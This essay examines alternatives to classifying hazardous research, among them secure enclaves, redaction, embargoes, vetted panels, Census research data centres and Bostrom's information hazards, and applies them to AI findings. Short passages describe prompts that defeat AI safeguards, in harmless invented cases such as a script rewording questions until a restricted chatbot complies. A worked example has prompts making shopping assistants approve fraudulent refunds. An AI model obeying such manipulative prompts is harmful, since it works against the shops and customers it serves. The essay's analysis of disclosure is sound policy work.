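# Controlled-access enclaves and partial disclosure as alternatives to classifying research

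## What does classification do to research, and what are the alternatives?

When a government classifies information, it legally restricts access to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. Governments classify military plans, intelligence and weapons designs, and sometimes science. Classifying a dangerous finding keeps it from most of the people who might misuse it, but also from most of the scientists who might notice that it is wrong.

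There are options between classifying a finding and publishing all of it. A statistical office can let approved outsiders work on confidential records in a secure room. A journal can print a paper with some passages removed, and a software company can ask for a delay before anyone discloses a flaw. People devised many of these arrangements for privacy or commercial reasons rather than for national security. They now matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because some evidence that an AI system is dangerous would also help someone do harm.

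### How classification works

In the United States, the main rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, cryptology and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". The official must also be able to describe the damage that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. The severity of that damage determines the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

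To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" the particular information. A physicist with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no general right to read other people's classified physics research. By contrast, people who request ordinary government records under the Freedom of Information Act no longer have to show a need to know, and the government has to justify withholding them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* (2026).

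The order also bars officials from classifying basic research that has no clear relation to national security, and from classifying anything to hide an error or spare an agency embarrassment. They must set a date or event at which the classification ends. The order includes a modest form of partial disclosure. When only a small part of a document is secret, officials should put that part in a classified addendum if practicable, so that the rest can circulate.

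### What outsiders add to a finding

A scientific claim becomes more credible when people with no stake in it have tried and failed to refute it. Another laboratory repeats the experiment, which it can do only if it knows the method. Critics check the data and reasoning and publish any mistakes they find, so that later readers don't build on them.

The best-known American statement of this case in a security setting is the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report after the panel's chairman, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel argued that only open review by the world's best experts keeps research free of logical errors, wrong paths and unsupportable readings of data. It warned that controls on communication could reduce informal feedback, delay the discovery of errors and make it harder for scientists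 to find earlier results. The panel's nineteen experienced members relied on judgement and did not measure these effects, but the mechanism is clear enough.

Classified research can also have reviewers, but they come from a smaller pool, and the government decides who is in it. Everyone else receives their verdict without the grounds for it. The Corson panel's work is an example. Its members held or received clearances, intelligence officers gave them three secret-level briefings, and six members with the highest clearance attended two more. The National Academies then reported publicly that the panel had examined cases of serious technology loss and seen no documented one that resulted directly from open scientific communication. Part of the support for the panel's findings is in a classified version of the six members' report, which only cleared readers may consult. Readers without clearance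 cannot recheck the cases and must rely on an unclassified version and the reputations of the panel's members. Those reputations are worth something, because the nineteen members included a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and three sitting university presidents, who would not easily have agreed on a convenient falsehood.

### The gray area of 1982 and the directive of 1985

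The Academies set up the panel in 1982, after talks with the Department of Defense, because officials feared that the Soviet Union was drawing military technology from American laboratories. The government had already begun to extend its controls. It had insisted that scientists withdraw papers from international meetings at short notice, and university researchers in microelectronics had learned that export controls, the rules on sending goods and technical data abroad, would apply to their results. Classification had worked best while the government held a monopoly on militarily useful knowledge. The National Academies observed that the government had lost that monopoly in some fields with both civilian and military uses.

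The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was indeed acquiring a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities. Most university research should therefore stay entirely open, and a little should be classified. Between the two the panel saw a small "gray area", and it set four tests, all of which a technology had to meet before any restriction was justified:

- The technology is advancing fast, and little time passes between a basic discovery and its practical use.
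- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Research on monoclonal antibodies moved fast but failed the tests because the panel saw no significant military advance coming from it. Aerodynamic design had obvious military uses but was a mature, slow-moving field. Some work on integrated circuits, where campus research led directly to manufacturing techniques, might pass.

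Even then the panel would allow only mild measures. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from taking part directly in a project it funded. It could also ask to see certain manuscripts when researchers submitted them to a journal, and would then have 60 days to seek changes. It could not order changes, but the National Academies thought that persuasion would nearly always be enough. The university would keep the right to publish, although the government could still use its ordinary power to classify work it had supported. The panel also wanted the government to record every restriction so that officials could judge the effects over time. The NSA already reviewed cryptography manuscripts under a voluntary agreement, but the panel doubted that other fields could copy it.

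President Reagan's administration set its own policy three years later in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive cites the panel's finding that universities were a minor source of leaks, but it has no gray area between unrestricted and classified research. It applies to "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, that the federal government funds at colleges, universities and laboratories. The products of this research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the mechanism is classification. Each agency must decide whether to classify research before awarding a grant, and must review its grants periodically afterwards.

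If a university laboratory with a federal grant discovers halfway through a project that one step of its method is dangerous, the funding agency can classify the work or leave it unrestricted. Most universities refuse classified research, as the National Academies noted, and some accept it only off campus, so a classified project would probably move or stop. If the agency leaves the work unrestricted, the laboratory may publish every step. NSDD-189 gives the agency no power to order the removal of one table or limit the full paper to approved readers. The agency can ask the laboratory to do either, and the directive does not prevent scientists or journals from withholding material voluntarily.

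A good argument for so blunt a rule is that researchers know before they begin whether their work will be restricted, whereas the Corson panel had found export controls vague in their reach and hard to understand. But the rule fits badly when one part of a finding is dangerous and another is scientifically valuable. It also leaves room for controls that Congress has written into law, because the ban on other restrictions applies "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". According to *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the directive relieved academics, but a closer reading of the text and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole for renewed control.

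### Controlled unclassified information

Outside fundamental research, agencies had long used their own labels for information that was sensitive but unclassified. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) put the number of these labels at more than 100. The White House's *Executive Order 13556* (2010) replaced them with a single system, controlled unclassified information (CUI). The CUI label covers information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy already requires agencies to protect, for instance because it involves privacy, business secrets or police investigations. If there is significant doubt about whether information qualifies, agencies are to leave the label off.

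Formally, CUI created no new power to restrict research, but a university whose project uses or generates CUI may have to meet a detailed federal cybersecurity standard and draw up physical security plans. The National Academies' *Confucius Institutes at U.S. Institutions of Higher Education* (2023) concluded that the category "has blurred the lines for fundamental research". In 2019, JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, urged the National Science Foundation to discourage the use of CUI to build intermediate barriers around fundamental research. JASON slides posted by COGR, an association of research institutions, call CUI protection "ill-suited" to that purpose. According to COSSA's *New JASON Report Advocates for Project-by-Project Approach to Sensitive Research Security*, JASON in 2024 preferred judging projects individually to imposing broad controls.

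Federal contracting rules seem to be moving in the same direction. A draft from the last days of the Biden administration exempted fundamental research in science, technology and engineering from CUI requirements. The AAU, a group of leading research universities, and four other associations objected that the requirements might still cover other fields, and that such security conflicts with research meant for public release. According to EDUCAUSE, a higher-education IT association, a new draft from June 2026 appears to exempt fundamental research in every field. That draft was not yet final that summer.

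For a hazardous finding, CUI would solve only part of the problem, because it governs how people store and share a document but doesn't require anyone independent to check the contents.

### Six arrangements between secrecy and publication

An **enclave** is a secure place or computer system where approved outsiders can work on sensitive material but take out only checked outputs. An economist might analyse tax records there and leave with a table of averages, but not the records.

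With **controlled release of copies**, an approved applicant receives a copy of the material and works on it elsewhere. This is more convenient than an enclave, but the holder has to rely more on contracts and the recipient's security.

**Redaction** removes particular passages or data from a document that everyone may otherwise read. An **embargo** withholds information until an agreed date or event. Both are forms of partial disclosure, and how well they work depends on whether they cover a finding's existence, its methods, its results or the artifacts it produced.

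A **vetted panel** is a small group of approved outsiders who read the sensitive material and report their judgement to people who cannot read it. How well this works depends largely on the gatekeeper, the body that chooses the panel's members and decides what they may say afterwards.

A **cryptographic proof** needs no trusted reader. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, someone could prove that they have solved a sudoku without showing any digit of the solution.

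### Hazardous evidence about AI systems

An AI **model** is a program that produces text, images, code or actions, and whose behaviour comes largely from training on data. Its **weights** are the numbers produced by training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. A **prompt** is the input a user gives the model. **Safeguards** are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. A **capability test** is a set of tasks used to find out what a model can do, including things its developer would prefer it couldn't do.

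Researchers who study the dangers of these systems produce several kinds of evidence that others could use to cause harm. The examples below are invented and harmless.

| Kind of evidence | How it could help someone cause harm | Harmless illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that defeat safeguards | Anyone can copy and reuse them | A wording that makes a cooking assistant reveal its owner's secret recipe |
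| Records of dangerous capability tests | A successful answer may be a usable set of instructions | A test of whether a model can teach a beginner to bake bread, where the record contains the recipe |
| Test questions and answer keys | They point to the difficult steps and explain them | The questions and answers of a driving theory exam |
| Weights | A holder can run the model and strip out its safeguards | A small model that researchers trained to insist that the moon is cheese |
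| Code for attacks or tests | It automates work that would otherwise take skill | A script that rewords a question until a chatbot with orders to avoid football discusses it |
| Accounts of how safeguards fail | They show an attacker where to push | A note that a spam filter ignores messages in capital letters |
| Discoveries that a model makes | The discovery is dangerous whoever holds it | A way to edit a puzzle game's saved file and gain points |

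The US government already classifies some work of this kind. In June 2026 the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* ordered officials to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA director decides which models cross the threshold for special treatment. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so an outside scientist who doubts the threshold has no right to see the tests behind it.

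A company that finds a dangerous prompt in its own model will usually decide for itself what to publish and whom to let in to check. Developers' cooperation with the new process is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing of models. The government can ordinarily classify only information that it owns, controls or commissioned. Older statutes reach further in special cases. The National Academies pointed to the Atomic Energy Act for nuclear weapons information and the Invention Secrecy Act for patent applications. NSDD-189 excludes proprietary research from its definition of fundamental research.

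## Which part of a finding should be withheld?

A company that finds a dangerous prompt in its own model can decide separately whether to announce that the prompt exists, explain how its staff searched for it, report how often it works, and print the prompt itself. Each disclosure helps critics and misusers to a different degree.

### Existence, methods, results and artifacts

A finding's **existence** is the bare fact that somebody found it. Its **methods** are how they found it, its **results** are what they learned, and its **artifacts** are the things the work produced, such as a genetic sequence, a program, a prompt or a trained model. Suppose a team learns to open a popular bicycle lock without the key. The finding's existence is the fact that the lock has a flaw. The methods are the team's procedure for examining locks, the results might be that nine locks in ten open within a minute,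 and the artifact is the bent piece of metal that opens them.

| Layer | What a checker can do with it | What a misuser can do with it | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Ask for evidence, and little more | Learn that a search is worth the effort | Defenders, regulators and the public, who otherwise don't know there is a problem |
| Methods | Repeat the work and look for mistakes in its design | Repeat the work, or aim it at other targets | Defenders looking for similar flaws |
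| Results | Compare them with other evidence and see whether they are consistent | Choose the most promising target | Regulators judging severity, and defenders deciding what to fix first |
| Artifacts | Test the claim directly | Use them at once, often with little skill | Defenders testing a repair |

An unskilled thief wants the piece of metal that opens the lock. A skilled thief may prefer the methods, which might also work on other brands. A regulator deciding whether to order a recall needs neither, but does need to know that nine locks in ten will open. If only the results are published, readers can check whether the figures add up but must trust that they are true.

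Anthropic and OpenAI have published little more than the existence of a finding. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. They named no affected algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

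Defenders learned that they should move to post-quantum cryptography sooner, but not how urgent the move was. Three days earlier, US agencies had disclosed that AI companies' discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how severe the threat was, while bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. The security expert Bruce Schneier had just pointed out in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026) that a result can be very important to cryptographers and still not break any real traffic. No one could tell whether these discoveries threatened real traffic without seeing the withheld results.

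That same week Anthropic announced another finding by unreleased models, a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, and released papers on it. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical, according to Caputo and colleagues. So only the finding with published papers had an outside verdict within days. Rumours had been spreading before either announcement, which complicates the comparison. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributes much of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had guessed that the companies were holding something back.

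### Bostrom's information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes, and four of his six forms are relevant to deciding which layer of a finding to withhold.

A **data hazard** comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. Artifacts are the main source, but a sufficiently exact result can also pose this hazard.

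An **idea hazard** is a risk created by spreading a general idea, even without detailed data. Bostrom's example is using nuclear fission to make a bomb, an idea that may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Even an outline of a method carries this hazard. So does the knowledge that a result exists, because showing that something is possible can make it more likely that someone will repeat it.

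An **attention hazard** arises when someone draws attention to a thing that is already public. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and a warning shortens that search, so the hazard comes from pointing out that a danger exists. Bostrom notes that the better defenders concentrate on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

Bostrom's **template hazard** is a looser category, covering processes, organisational structures and role models that other people imitate. Methods are the nearest match, because a laboratory that describes its whole way of working gives others a pattern to follow even if it removes every number.

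Removing a sequence from a paper therefore addresses only the data hazard, not the other three. Concealing the existence of a finding would address more of them, but Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

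Bostrom set out only to catalogue the harms. He did not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of openness, and anyone making a decision about publication has to do both.

### A rule for deciding

A reasonable rule is to withhold a layer when the expected harm from publishing it is greater than the value of the scrutiny and defence that people would lose without it. In symbols, withhold the layer if

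(p₁ − p₀) × D > S + F

p₁ is the probability of serious misuse if the layer is public, p₀ is the probability if it is not, and D is the damage that misuse would do. S is the value of the lost scrutiny, and F is the value of the lost defence.

The term p₀, which is easy to forget, covers everyone who would have found the same thing in a library, bought it from a criminal or worked it out alone. Only the difference between p₁ and p₀ counts against publication. The joint statement on cryptography cites an argument of this kind by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Goldwasser is right, keeping such a finding secret mostly just delays adversaries.

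The value of scrutiny is the chance that the finding is wrong, multiplied by how much publication raises the chance that somebody notices, multiplied by the loss from acting on the mistake. S and F should include only what people lose under the best available alternative to publication. If a vetted reviewer can check the layer, or defenders can receive a private copy, people lose less when it is withheld from everyone else.

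These quantities are all hard to estimate, and for a possible pandemic D is so large that a tiny guessed probability can decide the answer. The person guessing may also have an interest in the outcome. The US ban on classifying information to hide an error does not apply to a company that keeps its own embarrassing test results private. When the two sides of the rule come out close, a group has good reason to wait, because it can still publish later but can't take back what it has published.

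### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Several online shops let AI assistants approve refunds, and a university group finds prompts that make the assistants refund purchases nobody made. If thieves exploited the flaw on a large scale before the shops fixed it, they would steal $10 million. There is a 20% chance the group is wrong, perhaps because it tested an outdated version of the assistants. Shops that acted on a false finding would waste $3 million rebuilding refund systems that already worked.

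The group's method is a program that searches for working prompts. Publishing it would raise the chance of large-scale theft by 8 percentage points, so the added harm is 0.08 × $10 million, or $800,000. Publication would also raise by 50 percentage points the chance that an outsider catches a mistake, which is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $3 million, or $300,000. Shops could use the program to test their own assistants, which is worth another $200,000. The harm exceeds the $500,000 in combined benefits, so the group should withhold the program.

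The same calculation gives different answers for other layers. The rows for methods and artifacts each apply to the case where the group has published only the finding's existence and results.

| Layer | Rise in chance of theft | Harm added by publishing | Scrutiny lost by withholding | Defence lost by withholding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: such prompts exist | 1 point | $100,000 | $0 | $500,000 | Publish |
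| Results: success rate against each assistant | 2 points | $200,000 | $120,000 | $180,000 | Publish |
| Methods: the search program | 8 points | $800,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | Withhold |
| Artifacts: the working prompts | 25 points | $2,500,000 | $360,000 | $900,000 | Withhold |

Whether the group should publish its methods depends on what thieves already have. If they trade a similar program among themselves, publishing the group's version might raise the chance of theft by only 3 percentage points. The added harm would then fall to $300,000. The group should publish as long as the increase stays below 5 points.

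Withholding can become the better choice again if the group can get defence and error-checking without publishing. Suppose it sends the program privately to the shops, so that no defence is lost, and a vetted panel repeats the search. The panel supplies 40 of the 50 percentage points of error-catching, which leaves a loss of 0.2 × 0.1 × $3 million, or $60,000. If the panel costs $100,000 to run, withholding costs $160,000 in total and prevents $300,000 of expected harm.

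The case for withholding the prompts is more robust. Publishing them would make sense only if it raised the chance of theft by less than 12.6 percentage points, about half the assumed figure. Once the shops have private copies, that threshold drops to 3.6 points.

### Forty thousand molecules

In a 2022 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins divided a real finding in much this way. Urbina and Ekins worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company whose software proposes molecules that might become medicines. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons about how such software could be misused, which Urbina and Ekins had never considered.

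The software normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic, but for the conference the team made it favour them. According to the article, which Ekins reproduces in the slide set *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the software took less than six hours to propose about 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, which the team recognised from public databases and which had not been in the training data. Many of the others were new and were predicted to be more toxic than known weapons.

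Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Urbina and Ekins decided not to narrow down the list of molecules by computer or test any of them. Their journal article disclosed the finding's existence, headline results and general method, but left out the list of molecules and details of the approach that the journal's reviewers could see. The Swiss laboratory approved the text before submission. According to Ekins, the authors had already censored themselves before the editor and reviewers cut further details.

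Specialists could assess the article's main claim, that this kind of misuse is easy, without the withheld details. In *A different shade of grey*, the computational chemist Chris von Csefalvay (2022) wrote that almost everyone in the field knows that software designed to reduce toxicity can be made to increase it, and that the tools had long been open to misuse.

Readers could not check how significant the 40,000 molecules were. The number depends on a threshold they could not examine, and they could not tell how many of the molecules were near-duplicates or how many a chemist could make. Urbina told The Verge that nobody had verified the predicted toxicity and that there would be some false positives. Only laboratory tests could confirm the toxicity, but a published list would have let chemists judge whether the molecules were plausible.

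This mattered because the paper went on to propose controls on access to such software. Von Csefalvay thought that virtually all the molecules were very likely useless in practice, and that regulation would address a problem the paper had not shown to exist. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. Neither critic had access to the list of molecules. A few vetted chemists could have examined a sample and reported what share was credible, without publishing any structures. The journal's reviewers judged the manuscript, but readers got no separate assessment of the molecules.

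Under the rule, the authors were probably right to withhold the list. Publishing it would have spared a misuser some of the expertise that Urbina said the work required, and vetted chemists could have provided much of the scrutiny lost by withholding it. Whether to withhold the details of the method is a closer call. Ekins explains in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that adequate data, open-source software and modest hardware were already available. If so, publishing the details would have given little help to either misusers or critics, who could build something similar themselves.

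The hardest part to judge is whether to announce the finding at all. Urbina said he and his coauthors had gone back and forth because they saw no discussion of the danger in the literature but did not want to give bad actors the idea. The announcement led to a White House briefing and extensive press coverage, in which Urbina called the work "fairly easy" to replicate. Nobody has measured whether the announcement prompted anyone to try. In later slides, Ekins credited publication with more engagement on misuse but still asked whether the work should have been published.

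### How one layer gives away another

A skilled reader can often work out a withheld layer from the published ones, which is the scheme's weak point. Suppose someone opens a lock with a three-digit code and reports, "I counted up from 000." That is the method. "It took me four tries" is a result. Neither statement reveals the code on its own, but anyone who reads both knows that it is 003. A reviewer who cleared each statement separately would have disclosed the code.

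In the drug-discovery case, announcing the finding nearly gave away the method. A specialist who heard that medicine-designing software had produced toxic molecules could guess what the team had changed. The software needed less than six hours, so a reader who reconstructed the method could soon have a similar list of molecules. In a passage quoted by The Verge, the authors acknowledged that they could erase the molecules but not "the knowledge of how to recreate them". Withholding the list kept it from people who lacked the skill to repeat the work, but was a much smaller obstacle to a government laboratory.

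Even the choice of reviewers can reveal what a finding is about. In late November 2026, before the official announcements about cryptography, a new Cryptography Incident Review Group offered to assess results found by AI. Schneier, who had no inside knowledge, inferred from the list of names that the group expected findings about public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. A cryptographic proof can also give a clue, because the statement it supports is public. Google used such a proof to vouch for circuits that it withheld.

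The probability p₁ should therefore account for everything a capable reader could infer from the whole published package. Authors can estimate it by giving the public draft to a specialist who has not seen the rest and asking them to reconstruct what was withheld. If the specialist succeeds within a week, the authors have withheld about a week's work.

Authors can also make their results less precise, though this makes them somewhat harder to check. In the refund example, the university group might want to break down its success rates by type of wording. Thieves could learn the method from that table, and publication might then raise the chance of theft by 6 percentage points instead of 2. Publishing the results would then add $600,000 of expected harm in return for $300,000 of scrutiny and defence. The group should publish one overall rate for each assistant and show the breakdown only to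 the shops and the panel.

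## How do statistical research centres let outsiders use data they cannot take away?

Government statisticians already handle census and tax records in a similar way, publishing averages for everyone and letting a few approved researchers work on the underlying records. In the United States, these researchers use Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs), enclaves that the Census Bureau runs with universities and other partners. Most are on college campuses or inside Federal Reserve Banks. There were 37 in February 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* page.

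The arrangement depends on averages being safe to release even when the raw records are sensitive. A competitor could exploit a single bakery's payroll figures, but publishing the average payroll of 5,000 bakeries harms none of them. An economist who wants to publish that average can take out the whole finding and leave the records behind. This would not work for a poison recipe, because the finding itself is dangerous.

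### The Five Safes

Many statistical offices plan this kind of access with the Five Safes, a framework that Felix Ritchie and colleagues at the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. It divides the decision into five questions:

- **Safe projects:** Is this a proper use of the data?
- **Safe people:** Do the researchers know the rules, and will they follow them?
- **Safe settings:** Does the room or computer system prevent unauthorised use?
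- **Safe data:** How much could someone learn about an individual from the data as supplied?
- **Safe outputs:** Could the published results reveal anything about an individual?

Each kind of safety is a matter of degree, and being stricter about one can make up for being looser about another. If anyone may download a file, the office has to rely almost entirely on safe data, so it removes or blurs detail that many studies would need. A research centre leaves most of the detail in and relies on the other four kinds of safety.

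### Getting in

Suppose an economist at an American university wants to study how a new supermarket affects payrolls at nearby bakeries, and needs business records that include tax data. Under the Census Bureau's *Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), she should first ask the administrator of her local centre whether the project is feasible, fits the Bureau's mandate and is likely to benefit its programmes. She then applies through the Standard Application Process, a single website for 16 federal statistical agencies and units, and explains why public data are not enough.

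At least two subject specialists review the proposal, and other staff examine its legality and the risk of disclosure. The Census Bureau decides within 12 weeks, according to its *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* page. For requests to several agencies, the SAP Portal's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026) gives a typical maximum of 24 weeks. Time an applicant spends making changes does not count, agencies can extend the deadline, and there is no limit when a state government also has to agree.

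If the Bureau approves the project, the economist applies for Special Sworn Status, which lets an outsider see confidential records as temporary staff. She gives fingerprints, undergoes a background check and attends an interview. She must be affiliated with a US institution and have lived in the country for 36 of the past 60 months. The Bureau tells applicants to allow at least three to four months.

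She then swears a lifelong oath of confidentiality. The penalty for disclosing confidential information is a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both, according to the Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026). Title 13, the part of federal law that governs census data, still sets the maximum fine at $5,000, but the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) notes that a general law on fines may supersede that figure.

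The Bureau also punishes researchers who take out harmless results without permission. It suspends them for a first offence, bars them from new projects for a year after a second, and bans them for life after a third. Two breaches at one centre within 12 months can close it, so researchers there have a reason to monitor one another.

### Working inside

The economist works at a terminal with no hard drive, and the records stay on the Bureau's servers. She has no internet access and cannot bring in a laptop or memory stick. She may play downloaded music on her phone but not stream it. Her handwritten notes cannot leave the room. Until the Bureau clears a result, she cannot discuss it over lunch, even with a sworn colleague on the same project.

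Researchers on some projects can work from home, but only after starting at a centre. They must set aside one approved workspace, which an administrator inspects by video at least once a year, according to the Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research* page from April 2025. Several agencies, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics, do not allow remote work. The April 2025 page listed most census data mixed with tax data as eligible for remote work, but by June 2026 the Census Bureau was limiting remote work on its own data to projects without tax data, so this economist would have to travel to the centre.

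### Checking what comes out

Nothing leaves the centre until a disclosure officer has cleared it, which typically takes six weeks. The officer looks for figures that would let a reader work out something about a particular person or firm. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) requires each figure to be based on at least three people, households or firms. Some figures based on tax data must cover at least 10 firms for a state and 100 for a ZIP code.

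An officer who checked each table separately would miss some disclosures. Suppose the economist's first paper includes this table for one region (the numbers are invented for this example). The island has only one bakery, so the officer has hidden its payroll.

| Area | Bakeries | Total payroll |
|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | $20 million |
| South | 35 | $17 million |
| Island | 1 | Hidden |

Some months later she wants to publish a second table, which covers the same 76 bakeries by size.

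| Size | Bakeries | Total payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 employees | 50 | $12 million |
| 20 employees or more | 26 | $27 million |

Each row of the new table covers many bakeries, and neither is labelled as including the island. But the two rows add up to $39 million, so a reader can subtract the $20 million for the north and the $17 million for the south to get $2 million, the payroll of the island's only bakery.

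Rounding would not prevent this. The Bureau requires most statistics to be rounded to four significant digits, which would change each total by at most $5,000. The reader's answer combines four such totals, so it would still be within $20,000 of the bakery's real payroll.

To catch such cases, the Bureau makes researchers list every "implicit sample", a group that a reader could isolate by subtracting one published group from another. Here the implicit sample contains one bakery, so the second table fails. The first table is already public, so the officer can only change the second, for example by limiting it to the 75 mainland bakeries. Its total would then be $37 million, which reveals nothing about the island. If the economist had submitted both tables together, she could have merged the island with the south and reported 36 bakeries with a payroll of $19 million.

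Competitors can use a different subtraction to estimate a rival's figures. Suppose a town's three bakeries have payrolls of $10 million, $4 million and $200,000, and the economist wants to publish the total of $14.2 million. The owner of the second-largest bakery can subtract $4 million and estimate the largest rival's payroll at $10.2 million, only 2% too high. The Bureau therefore tests the total by subtracting the two largest firms' figures. The remainder must be at least a certain percentage of the largest firm's figure, and the Bureau keeps that percentage secret.

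Every additional figure gives readers another chance to subtract one result from another, so the Census Bureau also counts the estimates each project releases. A review board must approve a request once a project has released more than 5,000 estimates from the same sample, or if the sample has fewer than 30 people or firms for each estimate. Researchers are also supposed to look for overlaps with other people's publications, but the Bureau concedes that knowing every earlier release from the same data can be "difficult if not impossible". The check is therefore weakest when readers can subtract figures published by unrelated projects.

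For areas with small populations, the 2023 rules often require noise, meaning small random changes to the figures. In 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, declared any use of noise inconsistent with its policies and told the Bureau to prefer coarser figures. Research from the centres seems to be exempt. The Data Foundation's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* reports officials as explaining that the order does not cover work carrying the standard disclaimer that the views are the author's own, although joint projects with Bureau staff were still under review. Brookings' *What's the Noise?* also describes certain FSRDC projects as exempt.

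### Can the Bureau block a conclusion it dislikes?

The output check covers only the risk of disclosing the records. The Bureau's rules for officers use "approve" strictly in this sense, so an officer has no grounds to hold back a safe table because it makes a Census survey look bad. Clearance also doesn't mean that the result is right, and the economist's paper must state that its views are not the Bureau's.

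The Census Bureau has more influence over which questions researchers can ask. Title 13 allows it to swear in outsiders only to assist with its own work, so a project that uses its confidential data must benefit its programmes in at least one of 13 ways. The Bureau tells researchers that it uses them "to further its agenda" and that nobody has a right to be appointed. Reviewers also consider whether a proposal helps to maintain public trust in the Bureau. A nervous official could stretch that test to exclude an embarrassing project.

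Critics can meet the benefit rule, because finding faults can count as a benefit. Someone who suspected that the Bureau was missing thousands of small bakeries could offer to improve its sampling frames, the lists from which it draws its surveys. The rule is harder to meet for researchers whose questions have little to do with the Bureau's work. The bakery economist might have to add an analysis of survey quality that she would not otherwise do.

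Once work begins, the limits on a project's scope probably matter more. Officers will not release results that fall outside the approved topic. If the economist noticed halfway through that supermarkets seemed to be under-reporting wages, she would need new permission to investigate. The Bureau rarely expands a project's scope and never does so more than twice. It also withholds her final output until she has filed a report on the promised benefits.

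The Bureau has little reason to interfere with most findings about bakeries, whereas a company that lets reviewers study its own product has a direct interest in what they conclude. There is also some public accountability for refusals. For each one, the SAP Portal lists the datasets requested, the agencies involved and the criteria the proposal failed to meet. It omits the project's title and abstract, so an outsider can count the proposals that failed the benefit test but can't see what they proposed to study.

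### Delay, cost and replication

The economist will spend about eight months waiting if the Bureau takes its full 12 weeks to review the proposal, then four months to grant sworn status and six weeks to check the output. She will also need time to write the proposal and do the research.

Fees vary by agency. The Census Bureau doesn't charge researchers directly for its data, but the centres may charge for access, according to the Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* page. The Bureau of Economic Analysis expected to charge $7,744 for the first year of a project approved in fiscal year 2027 and roughly $2,000 for each later year. The National Center for Health Statistics charges at least $3,000 per project, and its *Fees and Invoicing* page lists a further $1,800 for each person who needs sworn status. Researchers who want to link their own data about individuals to Census Bureau records should expect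 to pay at least $25,000 per dataset.

*U.S. Census Data in Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2024) found that use of the Bureau's administrative data was growing but limited to established researchers at prestigious institutions. The access rules may not be the cause, since such researchers also have more money, assistants and practice at writing applications. The gradual opening of centres in new places provides better evidence of how access affects research. According to *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, this expansion increased the use of confidential data and helped applied researchers publish more policy-relevant articles in leading journals, so distance had evidently been holding some of them back. The residence rule still excludes most scholars abroad, whatever their expertise.

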